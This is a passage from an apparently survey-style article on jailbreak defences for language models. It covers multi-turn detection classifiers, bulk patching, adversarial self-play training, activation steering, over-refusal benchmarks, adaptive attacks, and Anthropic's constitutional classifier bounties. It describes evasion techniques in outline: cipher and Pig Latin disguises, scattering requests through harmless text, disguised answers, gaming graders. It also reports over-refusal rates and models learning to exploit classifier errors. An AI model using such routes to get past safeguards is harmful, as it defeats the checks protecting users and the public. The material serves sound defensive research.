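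Measured improvements can also be misleading. Some methods reward the model when a classifier rates its reply as safe. *ShallowDefend* (2026) points out that the classifier's mistakes become part of the training, and that the model may learn to exploit them. If researchers measure the attack success rate with a similar classifier, a drop could overstate how much safer the model has become.

*ShallowDefend* tests its defence by replaying scripted conversations, and acknowledges that attackers who adapt remain an open problem. A fixed script gives the defence an advantage. If the newly trained model refuses on the third turn, the fourth message is still written as if it had answered, whereas a live attacker would respond to the refusal.

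The paper also discusses evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. Some researchers therefore train models on replies that start out harmful and then become safe. Training on conversations in which the model gives a harmful answer and then returns to safe ones would apply the same idea to the failures that Yang and colleagues found.

Developers can also intervene while the model is running. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how far a model's internal activity has drifted from its usual assistant character, and limits the drift. The limit reduced harmful behaviour in case studies that included slow escalation by the user. But the researchers replayed the same user messages with the limit in place, so these tests do not cover an attacker who adapts either.

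### Classifiers that read the whole conversation

Instead of judging each message separately, a conversation-level classifier estimates the probability that the conversation so far is a jailbreak. It raises an alarm at the first turn $t$ for which

$$p(\mathcal{C}_{\le t}) \ge \tau$$

where $\mathcal{C}_{\le t}$ is everything up to that turn and $\tau$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets count every attempted jailbreak as positive, and others only the successful ones. An alarm about an attack that the model refused is therefore correct on some datasets and a false alarm on others.

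*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested the same detector with and without the user's earlier messages. When the detector scored each message separately, it missed 6.3% of harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 51.2% of harmless ones. With the earlier messages, it missed 4.2% and wrongly flagged 22.0%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations, which would mean that the detector raised 24 fewer false alarms with the earlier messages but caught only three more attacks. In this test, context mainly helped the detector recognise that a suspicious message was harmless.

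A false-alarm rate of 22% would still be far too high for a public chatbot. False alarms also add up over turns, just as a judge's false positives add up over attempts. A classifier with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm on each turn would flag about a third of harmless conversations within 20 turns.

The threshold can greatly affect how many ordinary conversations a classifier flags. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested several versions of a classifier on ordinary chatbot conversations. One version, with a threshold set on a different dataset, flagged all 120 conversations in an initial sample. The researchers then set the thresholds to catch 90% of the attacks in their own benchmark and tested about 1,000 conversations. One version flagged 12% or 20% of them, depending on which edition of the benchmark was used to set the threshold, and another flagged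 none. The researchers had removed conversations containing known unsafe keywords, so real traffic would probably cause more false alarms.

Language models used as classifiers can be overcautious too. In a medical test, *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) found that a classifier based on Claude Sonnet missed under 1% of harmful requests but flagged 16 of 100 harmless ones. One based on GPT-4.1-mini missed 5.4% and flagged 45 of the harmless ones. The harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of safe questions chosen because they resemble unsafe ones, so ordinary patients' questions would probably be flagged less often.

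A classifier is most useful if it can stop a conversation before the harmful answer. *PsychoPass* (2026) tested this using AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen jailbreak higher than a randomly chosen other conversation. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The paper's classifier, which tracks how a conversation develops, reached 0.70 with all six turns and 0.61 with only the first two. Llama Guard 4 reached 0.49 with four turns. Early warning seems possible, but an AUROC of 0.61 is too low to justify blocking anyone.

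*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) trained a separate moderator model on 2,177 conversations to reason about where each one is heading. It reports that the moderator lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks on GPT-4.1 by an average of 48.7% compared with other defences. GPT-4.1's general performance stayed about the same, but that does not measure how many harmless conversations the moderator would interrupt.

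A classifier also needs to recognise attacks that were absent from its training data. *Defensive M2S* (2026) trained one on 779 conversations, about half of them harmful, and tested it mainly on SafeDialBench, a separate collection. This is a better test than holding back part of the training set, although the same tactics may appear in both collections. To shorten the input, the method keeps only the user's messages, so the classifier can't check how far the model has already complied.

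*MT-JailBench* includes a harder test, in which the attacker read the replies and adapted to them. It tested its own combination of Crescendo and X-Teaming against a guardrail that tracks how a conversation develops over several turns. The guardrail's training data is very unlikely to have included this combination, though it may have included Crescendo. Compared with the main experiment, which had no guardrail, the attack's success rate fell from 88.7% to 84.1% on Llama 3 70B and from 84.3% to 81.1% on GPT-4o.

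## Can many jailbreaks be patched at once?

A patch is a change to a deployed system meant to stop jailbreaks that someone has already found. Developers can usually stop the exact inputs they have seen, but stopping inputs that nobody has sent yet is much harder.

Suppose several children get the hiding place out of the museum's chatbot by asking for it in Pig Latin. An exact-input patch would block only the messages those children sent, so it would fail as soon as another child changed a word. A family-level patch would block every Pig Latin request for the hiding place. A cross-family patch would also block other tactics, such as claiming to be the museum's director.

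Exact-input patches do little against automated search, which can easily produce new wordings. Family-level patches would help much more. FAR.AI's 67 techniques combine into more than 100 million variants. If a developer could stop each technique with one patch, and those patches also stopped combinations of techniques, the developer would need dozens of patches instead of millions. Cross-family patches would be better still, because each one would leave fewer attacks for the others to stop.

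A patch can also make the chatbot refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. If the chatbot starts refusing everything in Pig Latin, a child who asks in Pig Latin where the toilets are won't get an answer. Broad patches risk more over-refusal than narrow ones.

### Where a patch can go

The fastest option is to change the text the model receives, for example by adding a warning to the system prompt. This needs no training, but the model may not follow the new instruction, and a user may be able to override it. The extra text also becomes part of every conversation, including harmless ones.

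A developer can instead retrain the classifier that screens inputs or outputs. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor does this for each new threat in 16 to 24 hours. Such classifiers are small compared with the models they protect, and a developer can go back to the previous version if a new one is bad. But a classifier can only stop what it recognises in the text it reads, and it has no effect when someone runs the model without it.

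Developers can also shift a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) in a direction associated with refusal, without retraining the model. This requires access to the model's internals, so a company that builds a product on someone else's closed model cannot do it.

Finally, a developer can retrain the model. This changes its weights, so the patch applies wherever people use the new version, with or without a classifier. However, retraining may affect unrelated behaviour, and Ming and colleagues consider it too costly to repeat for every new jailbreak.

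It's hard to say which of these places is best, because researchers mostly test one at a time, on different jailbreaks. The first experiment on bulk patching did compare several filters with a change to the prompt.

### Rapid response from a single example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) observed in *Rapid Response* that people had broken even the best new defences within hours of their release. So they proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and, after seeing a few examples of one, quickly block the whole family it belongs to.

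The team tested this with six families of black-box attack, including PAIR, Crescendo and attacks that use ciphers. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each behind an input classifier, Llama Guard 2. For each family, the team prepared one set of attacks to learn from and another to test on, with different harmful requests in each. A third set used a variant of the family that was absent from the first set, such as a different cipher.

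All five defences relied on a step called jailbreak proliferation. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read one successful jailbreak, summarised its strategy, and wrote similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. The team made 1,000 of these attempts for each family and gave them to the defences, along with harmless prompts.

| Defence | How it uses the examples | How well it carries over to unseen variants |
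|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Fine-tunes Llama Guard 2 on them | Best of the five |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match them | Loses much of its effect |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Loses much of its effect |
| Classifier with examples | Shows Llama Guard 2 the five most similar known attacks | Loses less of its effect |
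| Added instruction | Appends a sentence to the user's message | Sometimes works better than on the original attacks |

With one observed example from each family, the retrained classifier reduced the attack success rate, in relative terms, by 99.6% on the same families and by 93.6% on the variants. After the patch, the success rate averaged about 1.3% over both test sets. If both sets started from the same success rate, that rate must have been roughly 38%, and the patch lowered it to about 0.2% on the same families and 2.4% on the variants.

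Text patterns also worked well on the same families, with a more than 15-fold reduction from one example. They were weaker on variants, as expected, because a pattern matches the surface of a text. A pattern the museum wrote to catch Pig Latin endings would miss a language game with different endings.

The retrained classifier let an average of 12% of attacks succeed across both test sets when it had no generated examples, compared with 1.3% when it had the maximum number. The team kept the amount of training the same by repeating examples when there were fewer, so the improvement came from variety. More examples also roughly halved the attack success rates for text patterns and the embedding classifier. The added instruction did better than the retrained classifier without generated examples, but hardly improved with more.

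Using a better language model to write the examples helped less than generating more of them. The models tested ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Going from the weakest to the strongest cut the success rate against the retrained classifier by about 40%, though not steadily, and made little difference to the other defences. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore probably generate more examples before paying for a better model.

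The absolute success rates are probably too high. Peng's team used the JailbreakBench judge, and Mu later found that this type of judge counts many failed replies as successes. The relative reductions should be less affected, because the judge would have overcounted successes both before and after the patch.

### What the experiment leaves open

Peng and colleagues patched many jailbreaks at once with one retrained classifier, which covered all six families. This is good evidence that a patch can work across a whole family, but no evidence that it extends to new families, because the classifier had seen at least one example of every family in the test. The team could have tested this by leaving one family out of the training data and then attacking with it.

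The defences seem to increase over-refusal only slightly, but the test was easy. The team measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real questions to ChatGPT, after removing inappropriate content. Refusals rose with all five defences, but only minimally with the retrained classifier, partly because the team set its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged. The harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, and the team acknowledges that the classifier may have adapted to that collection.

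WildChat also contains few prompts that resemble the attacks. Some of the generated cipher examples had lost their harmful content, so the classifier may have learned to block ciphers in general. Ordinary chatbot questions would hardly reveal this, but a user asking for help with a harmless cipher puzzle would notice.

Peng's team lists conditions under which rapid response would reduce real misuse. The developer has to notice a new jailbreak before it does much harm and update the system quickly. The harm should also require long use of a jailbroken model, because a patch made the next day can't prevent a catastrophe that takes only a single answer to cause.

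### Six rounds of patching in a live product

Later studies confirm that classifiers need updates. *DecipherGuard* (2025) tested four classifiers on harmful prompts, both plain and disguised with known jailbreak techniques. The best two detected about 82% and 77% of the plain prompts, and disguising the prompts reduced these rates by 24% and 37%. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applied three unfamiliar techniques to the kind of prompts Llama Guard was trained on and found a similar decline in its detection rate.

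Ming and colleagues describe how Sangfor repeatedly patches a classifier it sells. Between April and June 2026, the company needed to extend the classifier to 15 new threats. Some were jailbreak techniques, and others were types of content that the classifier had not covered. For each threat, staff confirm it and provide at least 30 examples. Three language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless.

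The system runs the current classifier on these examples and keeps every one that the classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the rest. It then trains a new classifier from scratch on the examples kept in all rounds so far. Sangfor releases the new version if it does well enough on the new threat and has not lost more than five points on any earlier one. The system needs about two hours of human work, while the manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours in total. The system succeeded for 14 of the 15 threats and failed on an attack in a language with little training data, for which the models wrote poor examples.

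The paper follows six of these threats using the F1 score. If TP is the number of harmful inputs the classifier catches, FN the number it misses and FP the number of harmless inputs it blocks, the score is

$$F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FP}+\mathrm{FN}}$$

A perfect classifier scores 100, and both missed attacks and false alarms lower the score. The table lists the threats in the order Sangfor patched them. The third column gives the score just before each threat was patched, with all earlier patches in place.

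| Threat | Original classifier | Just before its own patch | Just after its own patch | After all six patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
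| Mathematical disguise | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Old weaknesses did not return over these six rounds. No threat's score fell by more than a point between its own patch and the last one, probably because each new classifier also trained on the examples for all the earlier threats. A developer who trained only on the newest examples might not get the same result. Sangfor's release rule compares each version only with the one before, so small losses could still add up over many more rounds.

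The patches had much less effect on later threats, even though by the sixth round the classifier had learned about two other disguises and three other types of content. Earlier patches raised the score on a new threat by 3 to 11 points, and the threat's own patch then raised it by another 11 to 74.

In one case, more training on known threats seems to have made an unknown one harder to catch. After the fifth patch, Sangfor's system added a second stage of training to correct the remaining errors. Scores rose on all five patched threats but fell from 73.2 to 68.7 on mathematical disguise, which had not yet been patched. This is a single case and may be due to chance, but a developer who tested only the patched threats would have missed the drop.

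The evidence for family-level patches is stronger than in *Rapid Response*. The team rebuilt a published attack for each of the three jailbreak techniques and left those attacks out of the training data. The final classifier scored between 92 and 97 on them. This second check is useful because the six main test sets came mostly from Sangfor's own customers, though the same team carried it out.

Some of the improvement came from blocking fewer harmless inputs. The original classifier flagged 97% of the harmful role-play inputs, but also 67% of the harmless ones. After the role-play patch, it flagged 98% of the harmful inputs and under 2% of the harmless ones. The team had included harmless role-play requests, so the classifier could not succeed by treating role-play as a sign of harm. In patches for a type of content, every harmless example was on the same topic as the harmful ones. A gambling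 patch, for example, would include advice on how to stop gambling.

Training only on examples that the current classifier had misclassified or that were difficult for it lowered the F1 scores for gambling and role play by eight to nine points. For gambling, the share of harmless inputs that the classifier blocked rose from 1.5% to 8.8%.

Sangfor's system patches single requests and single exchanges, so it can't yet learn from attacks spread over a conversation. It also depends on someone noticing the threat. Ming's team compared it with *AdaptiveGuard*'s method, which retrains a classifier whenever it detects unusual inputs. The two kinds of misinformation never triggered retraining because the text looked ordinary, and the method's F1 score on misinformation about territory was only 18.8.

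### Retraining a model against an automated attacker

Instead of relying on attacks from real users, developers can have one model search for attacks while they train another to resist them, over many rounds. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses a single model for both roles. When the model finds an attack that works, it learns to resist that attack as the defender and then has to look for another.

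OpenAI has done this on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker model whose training took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent flagship models. The attacker earned a reward for each valid attack that worked. The defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so they could not do well by refusing everything.

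In a smaller version of the experiment, the success rate of attacks rose when the attacker found a new strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist it. The defender also got better at resisting attacks it had not trained on, with only small setbacks, and became more robust than defenders trained against an attacker that did not learn.

OpenAI then used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. To see whether the training generalised, the team sorted the attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half, and tested on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each area of use, and all attacks on coding agents, out of training and used them for testing. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and up to 89% in one. It resisted 95.9% of attacks from one especially effective family, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The two models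 differ in many ways, so training on GPT-Red's attacks may not explain all of the improvement.

Attacks that GPT-Red did not write are a harder test of the training. The team tried GPT-5.6 on the indirect prompt injections that had hijacked AI agents in a 2025 competition, and every attack failed. That is encouraging, but people wrote those attacks for older models and could not adjust them to the new one.

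Nearly all of these results are about prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks for harmful content and on multi-turn attacks. A defence against injections can rely on the fairly simple rule of ignoring instructions from sources that have no authority to give them. No such rule exists for jailbreaks, because the user is allowed to give instructions and the model has to judge the request itself. Repeated training may therefore work less well against jailbreaks than it does in these results.

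This kind of training also depends on the attacker continuing to vary its methods. OpenAI's early attackers trained against a single defender and often settled on a narrow set of strategies, so the team used many defenders with different weaknesses. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with much smaller models at Microsoft. The defenders were competitively safe and remained useful, but the attackers became less varied as training went on, and two published remedies did not solve this. The researchers warn that the defenders may therefore be less robust to unfamiliar attacks.

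A falling attack success rate during training may therefore mean that the defender has become hard to attack in general, or that the attacker is repeating a few strategies that no longer work. A developer can tell which only by testing with attacks from another source.

The false alarms that the training can cause are also easy to overlook. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a classifier on attacks from a model that keeps developing new ones, and reports that the classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine benchmarks. A classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%, so the figure is only meaningful alongside the share of harmless inputs that DARWIN's classifier lets through.

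### What patches break

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measured how much patches damage a model's responses to harmless requests similar to the jailbreak. It covers only white-box patching, since all the patches tested change the model's activations.

They first looked for cases in which a particular model had given harmful help, since prompts the model already refuses need no patch. They began with 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets and removed duplicates, malformed prompts and those without a clear harmful aim. They sent the remaining 15,314 to eight open-weight models. WildGuard, an automated classifier, classified 6,380 of the 122,512 responses as unsafe, or about 5%.

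The team then ranked each model's failures with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players from their game results. Here, each game was a language model's judgment of which of two answers was more harmful. People reviewed the top 200 failures for each model and kept 50, which gave 400 verified failures. Of the 309 different prompts among them, 241 appear for only one model, so a patch for one model would often have nothing to fix in another.

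For each failure, a language model wrote 29 similar prompts. Nineteen ask for the same harmful thing in other words, in French or Spanish, or with changes to spelling, punctuation or capital letters. Five keep the structure of the original but ask for something harmless, and the other five use its harmful words in a harmless way. If the original were "Where is the last clue hidden?", a harmless prompt with the same structure might be "Where is the cloakroom?", and one with the same words might be "How many clues are there?"

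The simplest patch in the study, activation steering (AST), changes the activations for every prompt in the same way:

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer of the model, $r$ is a direction associated with refusal, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The other three patches are designed to be more selective. CAST makes the change only if the prompt resembles known harmful ones. AdaSteer adjusts the strength for each prompt and can also steer the model back towards answering. AlphaSteer calculates a different change for each prompt, which should be close to zero for harmless ones.

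The researchers tested the patches on four small models. They also measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The table shows averages over the four models.

| Patch | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts not refused | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 points |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 points |
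| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% | −16.5 points |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% | −1.3 points |

Each patch made the models refuse many more harmful prompts, but also more harmless ones. AST was the most effective patch, but it also caused by far the most refusals of harmless prompts. With AST, Gemma 3 4B refused 72% of the harmless prompts that were similar to harmful ones. AlphaSteer and AdaSteer gave a better balance, though AdaSteer still made the models refuse about one in six of these harmless prompts.

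The exam did not reliably reveal this damage. CAST lowered the MMLU score of Llama 3.1 8B by only 0.07 points, but it lowered the share of similar harmless prompts that the model answered by 26 percentage points. The refusals on WildChat in *Rapid Response* could also understate the damage, because ordinary questions are rarely close to a jailbreak.

The patches led models to refuse different kinds of harmless prompts. With AlphaSteer, Llama 3.1 8B mostly refused harmless prompts that had the structure of a harmful one, but seldom refused those that shared only its words. With CAST, Llama refused more of the prompts that shared structure, while Gemma refused more of those that shared words. A test with only one type of harmless prompt could therefore make a patch look much better than it is.

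Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones either. On Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, the model with AST still answered 94.5% of the similar harmless prompts, among the highest shares for any patch, but refused only 62.5% of the harmful ones. With AlphaSteer, it refused the largest share of harmful prompts, 79.7%, but now also answered the smallest share of harmless ones, 74.8%. Canesse and colleagues take this as evidence that the trade-off exists in larger models too. Because the results differ between models, a developer has to measure the trade-off again for each one.

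The share of harmful prompts refused does not measure protection against new jailbreaks. The harmful variants are rewordings and translations, which test more than exact inputs but less than a new strategy. The test prompts were new, but the patches were learned from prompts of the same kind. The unpatched models also already refused 30% of the full set, even though they had answered every original prompt, so rewording or translating a prompt was often enough to bring back a refusal.

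The researchers compared WildGuard's labels with those of three people on 202 replies and found 92.6% agreement. WildGuard missed some refusals, so harmless requests may be refused slightly more often than the table shows. The test also does not count bad answers that are not refusals.

### Measuring over-refusal

Broad patches usually lead to over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for biological risks, cites an earlier comparison of 32 language models in which those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. It also cites research in which models learned to reason through a request before answering, which reduced over-refusal without making them less safe.

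Scale AI's *Fortress* measures both whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it answers harmless ones. It pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. For example, a request for a plan to commit a crime might be paired with a request for a historical account of it. Experienced red-teamers wrote the harmful prompts, which cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and crime. The public set has 500 harmful prompts, all single-turn.

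Each harmful prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the reply contains particular pieces of dangerous information. Three language models answer these questions, and the majority decides. The risk score, which should be low, is the average percentage of questions answered "yes", so a reply that contains half of the listed information scores 50. The over-refusal score, which should also be low, is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses, as judged by a fourth language model.

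| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| o3-mini | 30.05 | 5.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

The models at the two ends of the table fit a trade-off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least dangerous information but refused a fifth of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 refused almost no prompts, dangerous or harmless. The relationship is much looser for the models in between. Claude 3.5 Haiku and o3-mini had nearly the same risk score, but Haiku refused more than twice as many harmless prompts. Claude 4 Opus had lower risk and over-refusal scores than both.

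These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are of little use for choosing a model today, but comparing the two scores is still useful for testing a patch. If the risk score falls after the patch and the over-refusal score stays the same, the system has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If over-refusal also rises sharply, the patch may have done little more than make the system refuse more often. Scale AI keeps some of its prompts private, which makes it harder for a developer to improve the score by training on the test.

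A patch that works in one language may miss harmful requests or block harmless ones in another. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) extends the method to 1,235 harmful tasks in English and Korean, set in an American or a Korean context. Each task is paired with a harmless one that uses similar keywords, so the pairs are a good test of whether a patch is only reacting to keywords.

Neither benchmark measures how many ordinary users a patch would affect, because its harmless prompts were written to resemble harmful ones. A developer also needs to measure the refusal rate on normal traffic, where even a small increase can matter. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and a patch wrongly blocks an extra 1% of the harmless ones, it blocks about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one it could stop. That might be acceptable for a patch that prevents help with a biological weapon, but it would be much harder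 to justify for one that stops a chatbot from swearing.

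## Do patched systems hold against attackers who adapt?

Suppose the museum patches its chatbot against Pig Latin, then tests it with every message that ever made it reveal the hiding place, and none of them works any more. The next child will still notice within a minute that Pig Latin fails and try something else, and the museum has not tested how the chatbot handles an attacker who adapts.

Researchers call this kind of test static because the list of attacks stays the same whatever the defence does. In an adaptive test, the developer finishes the defence first, then the attackers study it, watch how it behaves and change their attacks in response.

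### Why old attacks make a defence look strong

Public collections of attacks mostly contain ones that worked on older systems. Developers read these collections and often train on them, so a new defence tends to do well on those attacks even if it offers little protection against others. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They got past all 12, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

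They blame the original tests, which mostly reused fixed lists of attacks or ran general-purpose attack programs without adjusting them to the defence. Researchers had found the same problem with image classifiers years earlier. Training a classifier on a fixed set of distorted images gave protection that soon failed. Generating new attacks against the current version throughout training worked better, but protected only against the kind of attack used. OpenAI later took a similar approach with GPT-Red.

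A static test also averages over attacks, so a success rate of 1% may hide one attack that works every time.

Nasr and colleagues recommend testing a defence with human attackers as well as programs, and telling the humans how the defence works. They also checked their own successful attacks by hand, in case the judge had wrongly counted a failed attack as a success.

Even a thorough adaptive test can't prove that a defence is secure, only that these attackers failed to break it, so it matters how hard they tried. Nasr's team gave its attackers ample computing power and, in some tests, more information than black-box access provides. The team wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not what resources they would need. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know that too.

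### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic has published unusually detailed adaptive tests of one defence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trains classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of content to block and content to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked content includes how to purify restricted chemicals, while the allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and the names of common medicines.

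A language model without safety training writes requests for every category on both lists, and replies to them. Software translates and rewords these examples, and disguises some with known jailbreak techniques. A model also writes new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, including some that take several turns. The team adds harmless requests from contractors and trains an input classifier and an output classifier on all of this data.

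As the model writes its reply, the output classifier estimates after each piece of text how likely the finished reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the reply stops there. Users can therefore start reading before the whole reply has been checked.

*Rapid Response* requires at least one real jailbreak to learn from, whereas a developer using a constitution can add a category of forbidden content, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers before anyone attacks. This is an advantage when the developer can predict a new danger, for example because the next model will know more about biology.

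The advantage is smaller when attackers put familiar content in a new disguise. The constitution lists content, not attack techniques, so the classifiers still have to recognise forbidden content in a form they may never have seen. Sharma's team found that larger classifiers were generally more robust, as were those trained on more kinds of disguise, though developers can only add disguises they already know about.

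*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post accompanying the paper, reports an automated test with questions about chemical weapons. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The attacks included disguises that the team had kept out of the training data, and some that it had designed to get around classifiers. The starting rate was high partly because the team had dropped attacks that failed even on a model without safety training.

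The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample, which is small enough to be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so chemists and chemistry students are the most likely to have ordinary questions refused.

This test was still static, since none of the attacks could change in response to the classifiers. No single disguise worked on all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the classifiers protect against universal jailbreaks.

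### Paying people to break it

Before the automated test, Anthropic ran a bounty programme that invited 405 outsiders to attack an earlier prototype. About 183 took an active part. The programme offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could submit an attack, learn which answers had passed, and try again.

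None of the 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The team put the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417, based on usage logs and participants' own estimates. If every hour had the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, the rule of three would give a rate below about one per 1,600 hours.

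However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A system that refuses nearly half of ordinary requests is easier to defend than one people would want to use, so this result supports the method only weakly.

The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was close to harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to contain many of the details on the grader's list. The programme also exposed a software error that a test of the classifiers alone would have missed. Users could see up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the output classifier had flagged a reply.

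Willison objected that Anthropic had counted only universal jailbreaks, since an attack that answers some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma's team focuses on universal jailbreaks because a novice who wants to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps. In an illustrative calculation, they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. For ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is

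$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or 0.6%. But an attacker can retry a failed step or look for the answer elsewhere, and someone with training may need help with only one step. For that person, a partial jailbreak could be enough. The calculation supports Anthropic's choice for novices, and Willison's objection for everyone else.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the classifiers in place. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 chats with it. For the first five days, nobody got through all eight questions. Four participants did so on the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

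The late successes are consistent with attackers learning as they went. The prizes may also have contributed, because Anthropic announced them only on the third day. Attackers found a universal jailbreak within a week, although the automated test had given no sign of one.

Anthropic notes that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and patched the flaws those users found.

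### The successor of 2026

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the first design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless text so that the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model answer in disguised terms, which looked innocent to an output classifier that couldn't see the question. Two such attacks made the model less accurate, lowering Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. The team still considered the weaknesses serious, since the large difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

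The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. It made the safeguards about 50% more expensive, so the team then looked for savings. In a two-stage version, a cheap classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. The first costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about a tenth of the traffic. The cost, as a share of what it would take to run the second classifier on everything, is therefore

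$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{10} \approx 0.43$$

The first stage can afford many false alarms, because a false alarm there only leads to a second look.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which uses numbers that the protected model computes anyway and so costs almost nothing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

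Combining an external classifier with a check on the model's own computations works better than using either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. An attack that fools the classifier may still be detectable in the model's computations.

Paid attackers tried to get past each version. The team counted a high-risk flaw when a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

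| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

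The clearest improvement is that the final version uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, which removes a common reason for not using such safeguards. In a month of real traffic, it flagged only 0.05% of requests. The paper compares this with the 0.38% reported for the original system, but the team's own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop in refusals came before the new design.

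It is less certain that the final version is harder to break. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The versions also protected different models, and the team changed the questions and payments partway through. All three newer versions had lower rates than the old design, so a real improvement is likely, but the ranking among them could easily be due to chance.

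Participants in the programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. They had found none for the two-stage version either, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. An hour from a typical participant is evidently not equivalent to an hour from an expert, so a large total of hours can give too much confidence in a system.

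### Looking across many exchanges

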